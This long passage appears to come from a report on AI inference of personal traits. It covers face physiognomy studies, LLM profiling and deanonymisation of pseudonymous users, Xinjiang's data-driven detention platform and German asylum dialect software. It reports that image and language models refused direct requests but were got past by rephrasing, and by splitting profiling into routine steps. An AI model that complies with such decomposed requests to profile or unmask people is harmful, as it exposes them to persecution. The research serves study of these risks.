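Such prejudices can also make a useless judgement of character look accurate. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can your face predict your salary?* describes research that used software to estimate MBA graduates' personalities from photos, then used the estimates to help predict their careers. The researchers had checked the software on other data, but these graduates had not taken personality tests. Their faces may have predicted success partly because employers liked how they looked. A police force could make the same mistake if it trained a model on arrests its officers had made because of people's looks.

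### Refusing to guess, agreeing to draw

AI companies train their models to refuse some of these requests. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) tested two older image models, one from OpenAI and one from Google. Both consistently refused to say whether a person was gay or straight based on their face, and each refused more than 90 per cent of the time when asked which of two people was more likely to be gay.

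The researchers then asked the models to alter 1,002 AI-generated faces to look gay or straight, combining each request with one of four racial or ethnic groups. They told the models not to add people, flags or symbols, because in a trial run the models had sometimes added a romantic partner or a rainbow pin. With up to five attempts at each request, OpenAI's model produced about three-quarters of the pictures and Google's produced nearly all of them. OpenAI's model often refused a request on one attempt and fulfilled it on another.

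Classifiers could tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones with 83 to 88 per cent accuracy, but did no better than chance at separating two groups of pictures from the same type of request. The models must therefore have made consistent changes. Hair contributed about half of the evidence a classifier used for female-looking faces and about a quarter for male-looking ones. When the researchers showed the models the altered pictures without saying how they were made, and asked for short character sketches, the models mentioned jobs in fashion and theatre more often for the "gay" faces.

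These accuracy figures are similar to Kosinski's, but his measured how well a model predicted what real people had said about themselves. The new figures measure how well classifiers recognised what an image model had been asked to draw, so they show that the image models draw a consistent stereotype. A detector trained on such pictures would probably flag people who fit the stereotype, such as straight women with short hair, and miss gay people who do not.

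The models complied even more often, more than 97 per cent of the time, when Datta and colleagues asked them to make people look as if they did or did not have a criminal record. Classifiers could tell the two sets of results apart with 71 to 87 per cent accuracy, although one prompt had ruled out mugshots.

Refusals make it harder for a curious neighbour or a careless employer to get a guess about someone's hidden traits. They do much less to stop a government, which can train its own model. Kosinski's work on sexual orientation needed only a free face recognition network, a standard statistical method and a set of labelled photos.

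### Whether accuracy would make it acceptable

Stark and Hutson's definition of physiognomic AI covers any software that infers a person's character, abilities, protected status or future from their body or behaviour. They call such software oppressive and unjust, and they doubt that rules on fairness, accountability and transparency would be enough. They also claim that it does not work. The evidence supports this claim for software that infers criminality, but not for software that infers sexual orientation from dating photos.

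Their moral objection is stronger without that claim. A correct guess about someone's sexual orientation takes away their choice of whom to tell. According to Datta and colleagues, 66 countries criminalise same-sex relations. A more accurate model would put more gay people in those countries in danger. The objection to predicting crime is that restricting someone because of a model's score, even a fairly accurate one, would punish them before they had done anything, as the Criminal Tribes Act did.

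da Hora (2026), in *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, objects to an earlier step. She argues that face recognition does harm as soon as it replaces a living face with a list of numbers and an institution treats those numbers as the authority on who someone is. No gain in accuracy could repair this, in her view, so she wants to abolish the practice. This explains why a person may find it so hard to dispute a match. But the argument applies to checking someone's identity as well as to guessing their sexuality. Those are different acts with different risks, and a ban on the second would leave a government able to do the first.

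Kosinski and Wang agree that such inference is dangerous, and they cite the danger as a reason to publish their study. They say the results disturbed them and that they thought hard about whether to publish. They decided that companies and governments already knew what the technology could do, while the people at risk did not. They had used only widely available tools, so they believed the study gave nothing new to anyone who wanted to misuse those tools.

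This defence of announcing the result is reasonable, but police forces have bought bad tests before. Officials could buy another because of a famous accuracy figure, especially if they take 91 per cent to mean that nine out of ten accusations would be right. A warning therefore needs to explain precision as prominently as accuracy, and to state that the model was trained on people who were open about their orientation.

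Kosinski and Wang do not expect privacy law to stop hackers or foreign intelligence services. They think gay people's safety will depend on human rights and on societies tolerant enough that exposure would do them no harm. That may be right in the long run, but it offers little protection to someone whose government treats their orientation as a crime.

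## Experiments that infer traits from text, online behaviour and medical images

Messages, search histories and medical records are more useful than photographs of strangers to a government looking for a hidden trait. A stranger's photograph has no name on it, and a face reveals little about what the person believes. People produce messages and records in huge quantities, usually through an account or file that already has a name, phone number or address attached. These also contain evidence of belief and association, because people write about what they believe and follow groups that share it.

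### Facebook likes and search histories

Michal Kosinski, who later ran the experiments on faces, published the best-known early study of this kind in 2013 with David Stillwell and Thore Graepel. They used the Facebook likes of more than 58,000 American volunteers. A like is a click that endorses something, such as a singer, a book or a website. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, a later paper on psychological testing, outlines the method. The researchers built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,000 things people had liked, and put a 1 wherever a person had liked that thing. They compressed the columns into 100 numbers per person, each summarising likes that tended to occur together, and predicted traits from those numbers.

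The model's AUC (how often it correctly ranks a pair made up of one person from each group) was 88 per cent for gay and straight men, 95 per cent for African Americans and white Americans, 85 per cent for Democrats and Republicans, and 82 per cent for Christians and Muslims. Fewer than 5 per cent of the gay users had liked explicitly gay pages, so the model must have relied mostly on weak clues, such as liking Britney Spears. But Kosinski and his colleagues took each man's orientation from his Facebook profile so, as with the dating photos, they did not test anyone who was hiding it.

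Other traits proved harder to predict. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) estimated the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their likes and status updates. The estimates correlated with real income at up to 0.43, which accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation. For personality, *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) in which the correlations between predicted and measured traits ranged from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion.

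Likes are partly public, but a government may be able to demand private records too. *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices*, a survey of research, describes a study that predicted people's religion and political views from their search queries. Another used the browsing histories of 250,000 people to infer their race, education and income.

### What people give away in comments

These studies needed a specially trained model for each trait. With large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, anyone can submit a person's writing and ask about its author without training a model first.

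Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested nine language models on 520 profiles from Reddit, a discussion site where most people use pseudonyms. The models had to work out eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-4, was right 85.5 per cent of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 63 per cent for income to 98 per cent for sex. It correctly placed one commenter in Melbourne because she complained about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre used there. The researchers estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as human profilers.

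The 85.5 per cent excludes traits that the researchers could not infer from people's comments. They had read the profiles to produce the correct answers, but could supply only 1,184 of 4,160 possible answers (eight for each of 520 people). They found a location for about half of the people and an income for a tenth. They then dropped the answers they were least sure of and tested the models on the remaining 1,066. GPT-4 got about 910 of these right, or 22 per cent of the original 4,160. Ordinary users might reveal even less, because the researchers had chosen forums where people were likely to discuss personal matters.

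The researchers also got the answers used for scoring by reading the comments, so a high score means the model agreed with careful human readers. If a commenter had lied about her age, both the model and the researchers could have been wrong.

Staab and colleagues did not test religion or politics, which matter more to a persecutor. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could tell Republicans from Democrats by what they wrote about other subjects. They used 3,511 members of a debating site who had stated their party, and 1,992 Reddit users whose comments were popular in a forum for one side or the other. On a scale where guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1, GPT-4o scored 0.69 for the debaters and 0.80 for the Reddit users. It still did well when the researchers filtered out political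 comments more strictly.

Debaters' arguments about religion were almost as informative as their arguments about politics, while posts about sport, music, fashion and films revealed much less. GPT-4o also rated its confidence in each inference, and it did no better than chance on the texts with the lowest ratings.

Everyone in this study belonged to one of two groups of equal size, and the Reddit users were active enough to have won approval from fellow partisans. A small group of dissidents would make up a much lower share of the people a government screened, and they would have good reason to keep their opinions to themselves.

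### Race in X-rays

In *Reading Race* (2021), the radiologist Judy Gichoya and her colleagues reported that standard image models could learn to predict patients' self-reported race from medical scans, which clinical experts cannot do. In the version they published in 2022, based on hundreds of thousands of images, the models' AUC on X-rays was between 0.91 and 0.99. The models also worked on images from hospitals that had supplied none of the training data.

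The researchers tested several possible explanations for how the models predicted race. Predicting race from body mass index alone gave an AUC of 55 per cent, barely better than chance, and predicting it from the patients' diseases gave 61 per cent. The models could still predict race from images that had been cropped or degraded with noise. The researchers could not identify the cue the models were using.

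The models learned to predict which group patients said they belonged to. Bodies can differ on average between groups that have no clear boundary, so the models' success does not mean they found the physical marker of race that German anthropologists looked for in the 1930s. An official could not tell from someone's self-reported race whether their grandmother had belonged to a synagogue. A government that used other categories, as South Africa did, would need to supply its own training labels.

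American hospitals usually record race, so a model that infers it from an X-ray adds little to the patient's file. The finding matters more where someone has deleted race from the file to prevent discrimination, because a model can still infer it from the images. *Reading Race* warns that if a diagnostic model used race to misclassify every Black patient, radiologists looking at the same images could not tell.

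### Agents that compile a file

Since 2025, researchers have moved from giving a model text to letting it find text itself, using agents. An agent is a language model that can use tools such as a search engine and chooses its next step based on what it has already found.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, divided the work among four agents that planned the search, collected comments, extracted personal details and resolved contradictions. They ran the system on 250 Reddit users, who had written an average of 857 posts and comments each. It produced about 86 attributes per person, at a fiftieth of the cost of human profilers. One user hinted at his height by worrying about whether he would fit into a small sports car. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 attributes and accepted all those the system had scored as high-confidence.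 But they too judged correctness without asking the users.

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts with a person's name and main employer or university, searches the web, reads promising pages and photographs, and uses what it learns to plan the next search. In the first test, on 30 computer scientists, the agent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found about 96 facts per person for less than $3. Of these, 93 per cent were correct, so each file contained about seven false statements. Three doctoral students doing the same job found an average of 15 facts in 18 minutes, all correct.

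The researchers then profiled 30 volunteers with various occupations. The agent took about six minutes per person and found an average of 68 valid facts. The volunteers checked their own files and judged 92 per cent of the findings correct. One volunteer had posted from cafés near work in one city and, at weekends, from another city. The agent worked out the weekly journey and where the family home was, and estimated the volunteer's wealth from the restaurants in the posts. The volunteer confirmed all of it.

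In the test on computer scientists, the agent was right about achievements such as publications 97 per cent of the time. For personality, values and beliefs, it was right at least 98 per cent of the time with two of the underlying models and at most 40 per cent of the time with the other two. Three of the four models found nothing about anyone's health. About half the participants were scholars, whose universities publish a great deal about them, so Chen and colleagues regard their results as a likely upper limit.

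Refusals did little to prevent profiling. Gemini's own research tool refused every request to profile someone, but the same model refused only 3 per cent of the time when the researchers' program split the task into routine steps.

When a person has posted very little, a model may rely on stereotypes. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave models only a username on X (formerly Twitter) and asked for the person's age, gender, social class and politics. The models had to label each person liberal or conservative, with no "unknown" option. On 27 fake accounts with few posts, the models used names and profile pictures to guess gender and politics, which biased the results. The biases largely disappeared among 1,384 real users, for whom the researchers report moderate to high accuracy.

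### Putting a name to a pseudonym

A profile of an anonymous commenter is of limited use to the police until they know who the person is. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could identify anonymous users, a separate task from classifying them. The researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their real names on LinkedIn. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent a summary of what each person had written. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and offered no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

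These people were easier to find than most because they had never tried to hide. The agent did worse on a set of interviews that Anthropic, an AI company, had published after removing some identifying details. Of 33 scientists who discussed their past research, it apparently identified nine and got two wrong. It refused or gave no answer for the other 22.

People who write more are much easier to match across forums. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues tried to match people's comments in a general film forum with their comments in specialist ones. When they set the threshold so that 90 per cent of the matches were correct, they found 3 per cent of the users who had mentioned one film in both places, and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

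The researchers also estimated how their method would perform if only one account in 10,000 had a match. They calculated that it would still find at least 9 per cent of the real matches, with 90 per cent of its answers correct. This is doubtful, because they tested it on only 5,000 accounts without a match. If the method wrongly named a match for one in 10,000 such accounts, a test of that size could easily miss the error, but the method would produce about eleven wrong names for every right one.

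### An invented profile

A hypothetical woman posts under a pseudonym on a cycling forum. She complains that fog has cancelled her ferry to work again, which suggests that she lives in one of three harbour towns. In another discussion, she mentions taking her last school exams in the summer the bridge opened. Only one of the three towns has a recent bridge, which opened in 2001, so she probably lives there and is about 43. She never joins club rides between Friday evening and Saturday night, which could mean that she keeps the Jewish Sabbath.

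She has not stated her town, age or religion, but the first two clues narrow the search to perhaps 500 women. A stranger with a search engine would struggle to list them, but a government with a population register could do it immediately.

The clue to her religion is weaker than it looks. Suppose 10 of the 500 women keep the Sabbath and all of them miss those rides. If 5 per cent of the others also miss them, because of weekend shifts or their children's football, that adds about 25 women. The chance that she is observant is then 10 in 35, or 29 per cent. Suppose she also mentions bringing her own food to the club dinner, as would 8 of the 10 observant women and 5 per cent of the others. Both clues would then fit those 8 women and about one of the other 25, so the chance rises to nearly 90 per cent.

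This calculation assumes that the two habits are unrelated among women who are not observant, but a woman who isn't religious and lives with someone who is might well have both. The first step could also be wrong. If the woman who wrote the post takes a ferry from a different town, the inferences about the bridge and her age are wrong too. She may have moved since writing it, or changed some details to protect herself. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, a review of earlier research, notes that accurate inference is much harder when people pretend to be someone else.

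### Whether everything reveals everything

Some privacy scholars have concluded from such research that there is little point in giving special protection to data about religion or health. If AI can infer everything from everything, they reason, a shopping list might reveal the same things. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) reject that premise in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*. They argue that many of the most striking claims about AI inference depend on "conceptual overfitting", which means forcing a complicated idea to fit whatever data are easy to get.

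Engelmann and Nissenbaum give the example of a study that claimed to find signs of depression in the colours of people's social media photos. The researchers paid online workers to fill in a questionnaire, labelled them depressed or healthy based on their scores, and compared the two groups' photos. A doctor would also interview the patient and consider their medical history. Engelmann and Nissenbaum argue that a model trained on the questionnaire labels has not learned to recognise depression as a doctor understands it, however accurate it seems. Errors can also build up when one inference depends on another, as when software infers how someone is walking from their phone's motion sensor, then infers their mood from their walk.

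The experiments support them on the main point, since the results differ greatly between traits and between people.

| Trait | Data | Result | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, as reported by the patient | X-rays | AUC of 91 to 99 per cent | Hospital patients |
| Sexual orientation (men) | Facebook likes | AUC of 88 per cent | Men who had stated it on their profiles |
| Political party | Reddit comments on other subjects | 0.80, where guessing scores 0.5 | Active partisans |
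| Location | Reddit comments | 86 per cent correct | The half or so who gave clues |
| Income | Likes and status updates | 18 per cent of the variation | American Facebook users |
| Personality | Social media activity | 8 to 16 per cent of the variation | Social media users |
| Health | Web pages about a named person | Three of four models found nothing | Computer scientists |

Models did well when a trait affected what people wrote, liked or joined, and when those people left plenty of evidence. The X-ray results pose a problem for Engelmann and Nissenbaum's argument. Nobody could explain why a chest X-ray would reveal a patient's self-reported race, yet the models worked in new hospitals. A link can therefore be reliable without making conceptual sense, and researchers have to test each one.

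Most of these experiments used public data, so they may also understate what a state could do. A blank in a Reddit profile shows only that the person did not mention something there. Someone who never posts anything may still have a phone, a bank card and a medical file.

Engelmann and Nissenbaum would probably not persuade an official who did not care whether a category made sense. South African officials classified people by race without a coherent definition of race, and a police force could treat people as extremists whenever a model flags them.

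Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that AI makes it harder to protect privacy by type of data alone. They would keep the special categories, but also consider whom the data are about, who sends and receives them, and on what conditions. By that standard, sending an X-ray to a radiologist is very different from sending it to the police, even though the image contains the same clues to race.

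## Data-driven detention in Xinjiang

In March 2017 a Uyghur woman in Aksu, a prefecture in far western China, received four calls from a foreign phone number. A police data system recorded the length of each call to the second and flagged her for "links to sensitive countries". Officials then sent her to a political education camp. The campaign group Human Rights Watch (2020), which calls her Ms T in *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims*, called the number and reached her sister.

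Ms T comes from Xinjiang, a region of about 26 million people. Some 45 per cent of them are Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people with their own Turkic language. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) reports that Uyghurs rioted in the regional capital in 2009 and killed nearly 200 people, most of them from China's Han majority. A series of deadly attacks on civilians in several Chinese cities began in 2013. In May 2014 the government launched a "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism, which it linked to separatism and religious "extremism". In 2017 it began filling a network of camps with Uyghurs, Kazakhs and members of other mostly Muslim minorities.

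Officials chose many of the detainees using the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which the state-owned military contractor CETC built for the Xinjiang authorities.

### What the platform collected

The most detailed account of how the platform worked is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organisation obtained a November 2017 version of the mobile app that officials used to communicate with the platform, and a Berlin security company reverse-engineered it. The analysts could read many of the forms, menus and instructions, but they had no password and did not connect to the police servers. They could therefore establish what officials had to ask and report, but not how the central computers processed the answers.

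The platform linked its records to each person's national identity number. Cameras, some with face recognition, supplied sightings, and devices called wifi sniffers collected the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. Some checkpoints covertly collected the same information from people's phones as they walked through. From July 2016, drivers had to swipe their identity cards to buy petrol. The platform also drew on records of parcel deliveries and electricity use.

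Officials also visited people at home and entered details the sensors could not detect, such as height, blood type, religious status and activities abroad. The UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2022) says the authorities expanded these visits in December 2017 and sent more than a million officials to live for a week in people's homes, mainly in rural areas. People who had experienced such stays told the office that they could not refuse them and were not allowed to pray or speak their own language while the visitors were there.

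The authorities also collected DNA samples, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65, and voice samples from people applying for passports. This came close to Louis Herbette's idea of measuring the inhabitants of a whole region.

### From a flag to a visit

The app listed 36 types of person for special attention. They included unofficial imams, people back from abroad, households that used an unusual amount of electricity, people who had given up their smartphones, and anyone who avoided the neighbours and seldom used the front door. It also treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, Viber and many virtual private networks, which people use to get around censorship.

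When the platform detected something irregular, it sent an official an "investigative mission". For example, if the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner, the official had to find out why and choose a reason from a menu, such as that the car was borrowed, hired or recently sold. The official then recorded whether the person seemed suspicious and whether the police should investigate further. The app had similar forms for people whose phones had disappeared from the network and for people who had stayed abroad "too long".

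Some missions required officials to question people who had done nothing irregular themselves but were related to someone who had opened a new phone account, left the country three days earlier or become impossible to contact. People could not avoid this suspicion by behaving carefully, because it depended on what their relatives did.

At checkpoints, the platform flagged people on its lists, with instructions for officers to collect information from them, hold them for questioning or arrest them immediately. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim had spent several weeks in police detention. A week after his release, he set off an alarm at the entrance to a shopping centre. When he protested that the police had let him go because he was innocent, an officer advised him to keep away from public places.

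### From suspicion to detention

The clearest evidence that flags led to detention comes from secret briefings that ICIJ published in November 2019. One of them, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), covers a single week in June 2017 in the four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. The platform sent local authorities the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons". After checking them, officials reported these results:

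| Result | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

The bulletin has no category for people whom officials had cleared. At most the unexplained 2 per cent were cleared, unless some of the people under surveillance had been cleared too. Some regional figures in the English translation do not quite add up to the totals, so the exact numbers may be slightly off, but the proportions are probably about right.

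The Chinese government says it arrested 12,995 terrorists in Xinjiang between 2014 and early 2019. In one week, officials in these four prefectures sent more people than that to "education and training".

Another briefing, *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20*, describes how the platform searched a much larger group, the 1,869,310 Uyghurs who had used a file-sharing app called Kuai Ya (Zapya in English). The authorities associated the app with extremist videos. The platform identified 40,557 users who also had "harmful tags", for instance because they were unauthorised imams or knew one. Local officials had to investigate these people one by one and report within three days. They were to put anyone they could not clear of suspicion in "concentrated training". As in Canada's polygraph tests, suspects had to prove their innocence, but the penalty for failing was detention rather than the loss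 of a job.

Leaked lists of detainees give reasons for individual detentions. Ms T's name comes from a spreadsheet of more than 2,000 people in part of Aksu, which an anonymous source passed to Radio Free Asia in 2018. Human Rights Watch showed it to Uyghurs abroad, who recognised 18 people on it as close relatives. The reasons listed include studying the Quran without permission (in one man's case, in the mid-1980s), wearing a veil, travelling to another Chinese city, repeatedly switching off a phone, and being born after the 1980s.

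About a tenth of the entries mention terrorism or extremism, but none accuses the detainee of committing, supporting or planning violence. About four in five of the detainees in this group were listed because of somebody else, such as a relative who had shared a forbidden video.

The Aksu spreadsheet includes only people who were detained after the platform flagged them, so it does not show how many people officials checked and left alone, or what share of all detainees came to their attention in some other way. A second leaked document, the Karakax List, covers 311 people from one district and records whether officials thought they should remain in the camps. It mentions the platform repeatedly, so the data apparently influenced releases as well as arrests.

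OHCHR compared the leaked documents with laws, official statements, satellite images and 40 interviews, and did not base any finding on a leaked document alone. Of the people interviewed, 26 said they had been detained or had worked in the facilities. The former detainees generally spent two to 18 months there, without a lawyer and without knowing how long they would have to stay. The interviewees described facilities in at least eight places, and their accounts agreed with the documents on many points. However, 40 people cannot represent a whole region, and OHCHR conducted most of the interviews remotely.

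Nobody outside the government knows how many people it detained. Estimates range from tens of thousands to more than a million. One set of studies suggests that 10 to 20 per cent of adults from the minorities in certain counties and townships were in some form of detention in 2017 and 2018. OHCHR could not confirm any total, but concluded that the camps held a substantial proportion of these minorities.

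### Ethnicity on the card, untrustworthiness in the data

Chinese identity cards state the holder's ethnicity, so the police in Xinjiang rarely had to infer it. They wanted to use the platform to judge people's loyalty. The Aksu spreadsheet lists some people as "generally untrustworthy" and others as having "unstable thoughts".

Officials decided what counted as untrustworthy, and the platform applied their criteria, so the system's precision can't be measured against any independent fact. If the aim had been to find people planning violence, the reasons officials recorded in Aksu suggest that its precision would have been extremely low.

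Most of the behaviour the app treated as suspicious has nothing to do with ethnicity or religion. A Han family can use too much electricity or lend someone a car, and the platform seems to have collected data on everyone in Xinjiang. Yet Human Rights Watch is confident that everyone on the Aksu spreadsheet is Uyghur, while about a fifth of the area's population is not. If officials had applied the rules equally, the spreadsheet would probably include roughly 400 people from other groups. The religious criteria explain part of the difference, but they can hardly explain why nobody from those groups was detained for travelling or switching off a phone.

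Ethnicity mattered at several points in the process. The analysis of file-sharing started with Uyghur users. OHCHR also cites reports that officers systematically checked members of minorities at roadblocks while other people passed through "green channels". So the state used recorded ethnicity to decide whom to suspect, and behavioural data to choose among those suspects.

### Software that labels people as Uyghur

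Police cannot check an identity card when they have only a trace of blood or a face on a street camera. In 2014 a Yale University geneticist shared DNA samples with a researcher from China's Ministry of Public Security. According to Human Rights Watch, the collaboration enabled the ministry to identify people as Uyghur from their DNA. Thermo Fisher, an American company, supplied some of the DNA sequencers that the Xinjiang police used. In February 2019 it announced that it would stop selling them in Xinjiang.

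Chinese companies also developed cameras and software to recognise Uyghurs by their faces. In 2019 IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, found that Hikvision was advertising a camera with this function on its Chinese website. Hikvision deleted the page after IPVM asked about it. In 2020 IPVM and the *Washington Post* reported on a 2018 document showing that Huawei had tested face recognition software from another company, Megvii, including an alarm for Uyghur faces. Huawei replied that this was only a test and that nobody had used the function in practice. Megvii said it did not design its systems to label ethnic groups. Alibaba, whose cloud computing division had built a similar feature, said it had never supplied the feature to a customer and had removed ethnic labels from its products.

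There is better evidence of actual use in Sanmenxia, a city in central China. The *New York Times* reported in April 2019 that the police there had run software 500,000 times in a month to check whether people were Uyghur. Few Uyghurs live in such cities, so even a fairly accurate classifier would mostly flag people who are not Uyghur. But the police could then check identity cards, which would quickly correct the mistakes. This kind of inference would add most to police power outside Xinjiang, where officers could not check everyone's papers to find a small minority.

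### How much of it was automatic

James Mulvenon, an expert on classified Chinese documents who examined the leaked files for ICIJ, described the platform as a machine-learning system that substitutes artificial intelligence for human judgement. Human Rights Watch found that much of the platform appeared to work by simpler "if a, then b" rules, such as investigating anyone whose car was registered to somebody else. The organisation could not examine the central system, so it may have missed more advanced methods.

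The bulletins fit the simpler account better. *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* reports that at least 4,122 people had used the same identity card to open and close an account at least three times. An ordinary database can produce such a list. Bulletin No. 14 mentions weights and tells prefectures to take tougher measures against people with more harmful tags. This is a scoring system, but officials could run it without machine learning. Artificial intelligence probably mattered more for matching faces on camera to names.

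Officials also had a lot of influence over who was detained. One who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that the early arrests were for spreading terrorist videos or joining riots. Then the authorities set arrest quotas for every area, and "we began to arrest people randomly", including drunks, people who argued with their neighbours and people considered lazy. Some former detainees told OHCHR they had also heard that officials had a quota to fill.

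The same official later did the opposite, when the platform was sending more tasks than anyone could complete properly and officials resorted to leading questions. If the system had lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had been working in his fields, and when he said yes they recorded that everything was fine. This is one person's account, but tired officials could plausibly behave this way. They had a freedom similar to that of the Utrecht detectives who let Jews go, but less of it, because the app scored their performance and logged their location when they submitted a report, and the campaign also detained officials it considered disloyal.

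The platform therefore probably mattered mainly because it produced names faster than local police could have, and made officials respond to each one. It could do both even if its assessments of people's character were poor.

### The government's account

China's government says that Xinjiang faced a serious terrorist threat and that the authorities responded according to law. By the government's account, the courts punished serious offenders, while people guilty of minor offences went to vocational centres to learn Mandarin, the law and a trade. It told a UN committee that the centres were "schools by nature", and officials said that trainees could leave at any time. When ICIJ published the leaked documents, the Chinese embassy in London called them "pure fabrication and fake news".

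The attacks were real, and some Uyghurs had joined armed groups in Syria and Afghanistan, but the government's description of the camps does not fit the other evidence. None of the former detainees OHCHR interviewed had been able to leave or go home for a visit, and all of them had seen guards with guns or batons. A leaked camp manual includes instructions for staff to double-lock the dormitory doors and prevent escapes during lessons, meals and toilet breaks. Mulvenon found that the manual and the bulletins matched every classified Chinese template he had seen.

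The detentions also had a weak legal basis. The main wave of detentions began in April 2017, and the region did not amend its rules to authorise the centres until October 2018. Several detainees told OHCHR that they had to choose their offences from a list of 72 or 75, often after months in detention.

The government also says that Xinjiang has had no terrorist incident since 2016. If so, the attacks had stopped before most of the detentions began. The government could still argue that the camps prevented new attacks, but it would have to explain how detaining people for installing WhatsApp or receiving calls from a sister helped to prevent them.

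OHCHR concluded that the detentions were arbitrary and discriminatory, and that they may constitute crimes against humanity. China's mission in Geneva said that the assessment presumed guilt and relied on lies by "anti-China forces", according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2022). The government also published a 131-page reply with a chronology of extremist activity in the region, according to the Macau Daily Times. A regional spokesman quoted in China Daily, a state newspaper, said that ethnic discrimination "doesn't exist in Xinjiang". The government had not given OHCHR the detailed data it requested in March 2021, and it has never said how many people passed through the centres, although these figures could have settled some of the disagreement.

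### The six questions

| Question | Xinjiang |
|---|---|
| Who defined the category? | Laws and party directives defined "extremism" vaguely. The platform applied officials' criteria, and police and local committees decided who was untrustworthy. |
| Did records name and locate people? | Yes, by identity number, with frequent updates from phones, vehicles and checkpoints. |
| Who could obtain them? | The police, party officials and the officials who visited homes. Seeing a person's full profile required a superior's approval. |
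| What legal consequences followed? | Questioning, restrictions on travel, detention in a camp or criminal prosecution. |
| Could people appeal or leave? | National law allows some appeals, but no detainee OHCHR interviewed felt able to challenge being sent to a camp. |
| What emergency lifted the limits? | A campaign against terrorism, which began after a series of attacks. |

Authorities in Xinjiang had few limits on detention to remove. Human Rights Watch found no sign that prosecutors or courts had approved the detentions listed in the Aksu spreadsheet, although China's constitution requires one of them to approve every arrest.

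### The platform after the camps

The government says it closed the centres in 2019, when all the trainees had "graduated". OHCHR could not confirm this, and in 2022 it noted that the laws behind the system were still in force. It also found signs that the authorities were sending more people to prison, and for longer. Unlike detention in the centres, a prison sentence requires a court conviction, but Chinese courts convict 99.9 per cent of defendants in criminal cases.

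By 2018 and 2019 officials were also using the platform's data to screen applicants for police jobs and anti-poverty programmes, and to choose politically reliable Uyghurs for transfer to factories elsewhere in China, often under coercive conditions. A procurement document from January 2020 describes a platform of the same name that CETC built for Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, for about 281 million yuan (nearly $43 million). Ningxia has China's highest concentration of Hui, another Muslim minority.

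The app and the leaked files date from 2017 to 2019, so they do not show how the Xinjiang police use the platform in 2026. In the 2017 version of the app, the questions about communications mostly concerned whom people contacted, which software they used and whether their phones held "suspicious" content. Language models have since made it easy to analyse what people write as well.

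## Trait inference in migration control, policing and war

The Xinjiang police faced almost no scrutiny from courts. Governments that answer to courts and parliaments also use software to judge people, most often migrants, who may arrive without papers and have few ways to object. These systems can do serious harm without amounting to persecution, and several only test a claim the person has already made.

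### Germany's dialect software

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees began using dialect recognition software, known as DIAS, in 2017. The Sussex Centre for Migration Research links its introduction to the large number of asylum seekers who arrived in 2015 and 2016 and to the scandal over Franco A., a German far-right extremist who had obtained protection by posing as a Syrian.

The office tests applicants over the age of 14 whose identity documents are missing or look forged. Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026) describes the procedure. The applicant spends two or three minutes describing a picture over the phone in their mother tongue. The software compares the recording with statistical models of several dialects and gives a probability for each, such as 85 per cent Gulf Arabic, 10 per cent Levantine and 5 per cent Maghrebi. An official then considers whether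 the most likely dialect fits the country the applicant named.

The most detailed figures come from *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, the German federal government's August 2022 reply to questions from members of parliament. The Federal Office for Migration and Refugees ran 15,052 dialect recognition tests in 2021. By 2022 the software's accuracy was about 85 per cent for Arabic dialects, but only 73 per cent for Persian and Dari. The 2021 results did not support 22.5 per cent of the accounts given by first-time applicants without a passport.

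These figures allow a rough estimate of how many of those people were telling the truth. If the software is right 85 per cent of the time, both for applicants who give their true origin and for those who lie, it would contradict 15 per cent of applicants even if everybody told the truth. For it to contradict 22.5 per cent, about 107 in every 1,000 applicants would have to be lying. The software would contradict 91 of those 107 and 134 of the 893 honest applicants, so about 60 per cent of the people it contradicted would be honest. The real share could be higher or lower, because accuracy in tests may not carry over to a nervous applicant on a telephone line.

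Dishonesty is unlikely to explain how quickly the results for some countries changed. The share of Yemenis' accounts that the software failed to support rose from 9 per cent in 2021 to 72 per cent in the first half of 2022. For Sudanese applicants, it rose from 46 to 71 per cent. Yemenis took fewer than 200 tests in that half-year, so chance may have contributed to their result. The office had also retrained its Arabic models in 2021, and none of the five was specifically Yemeni or Sudanese.

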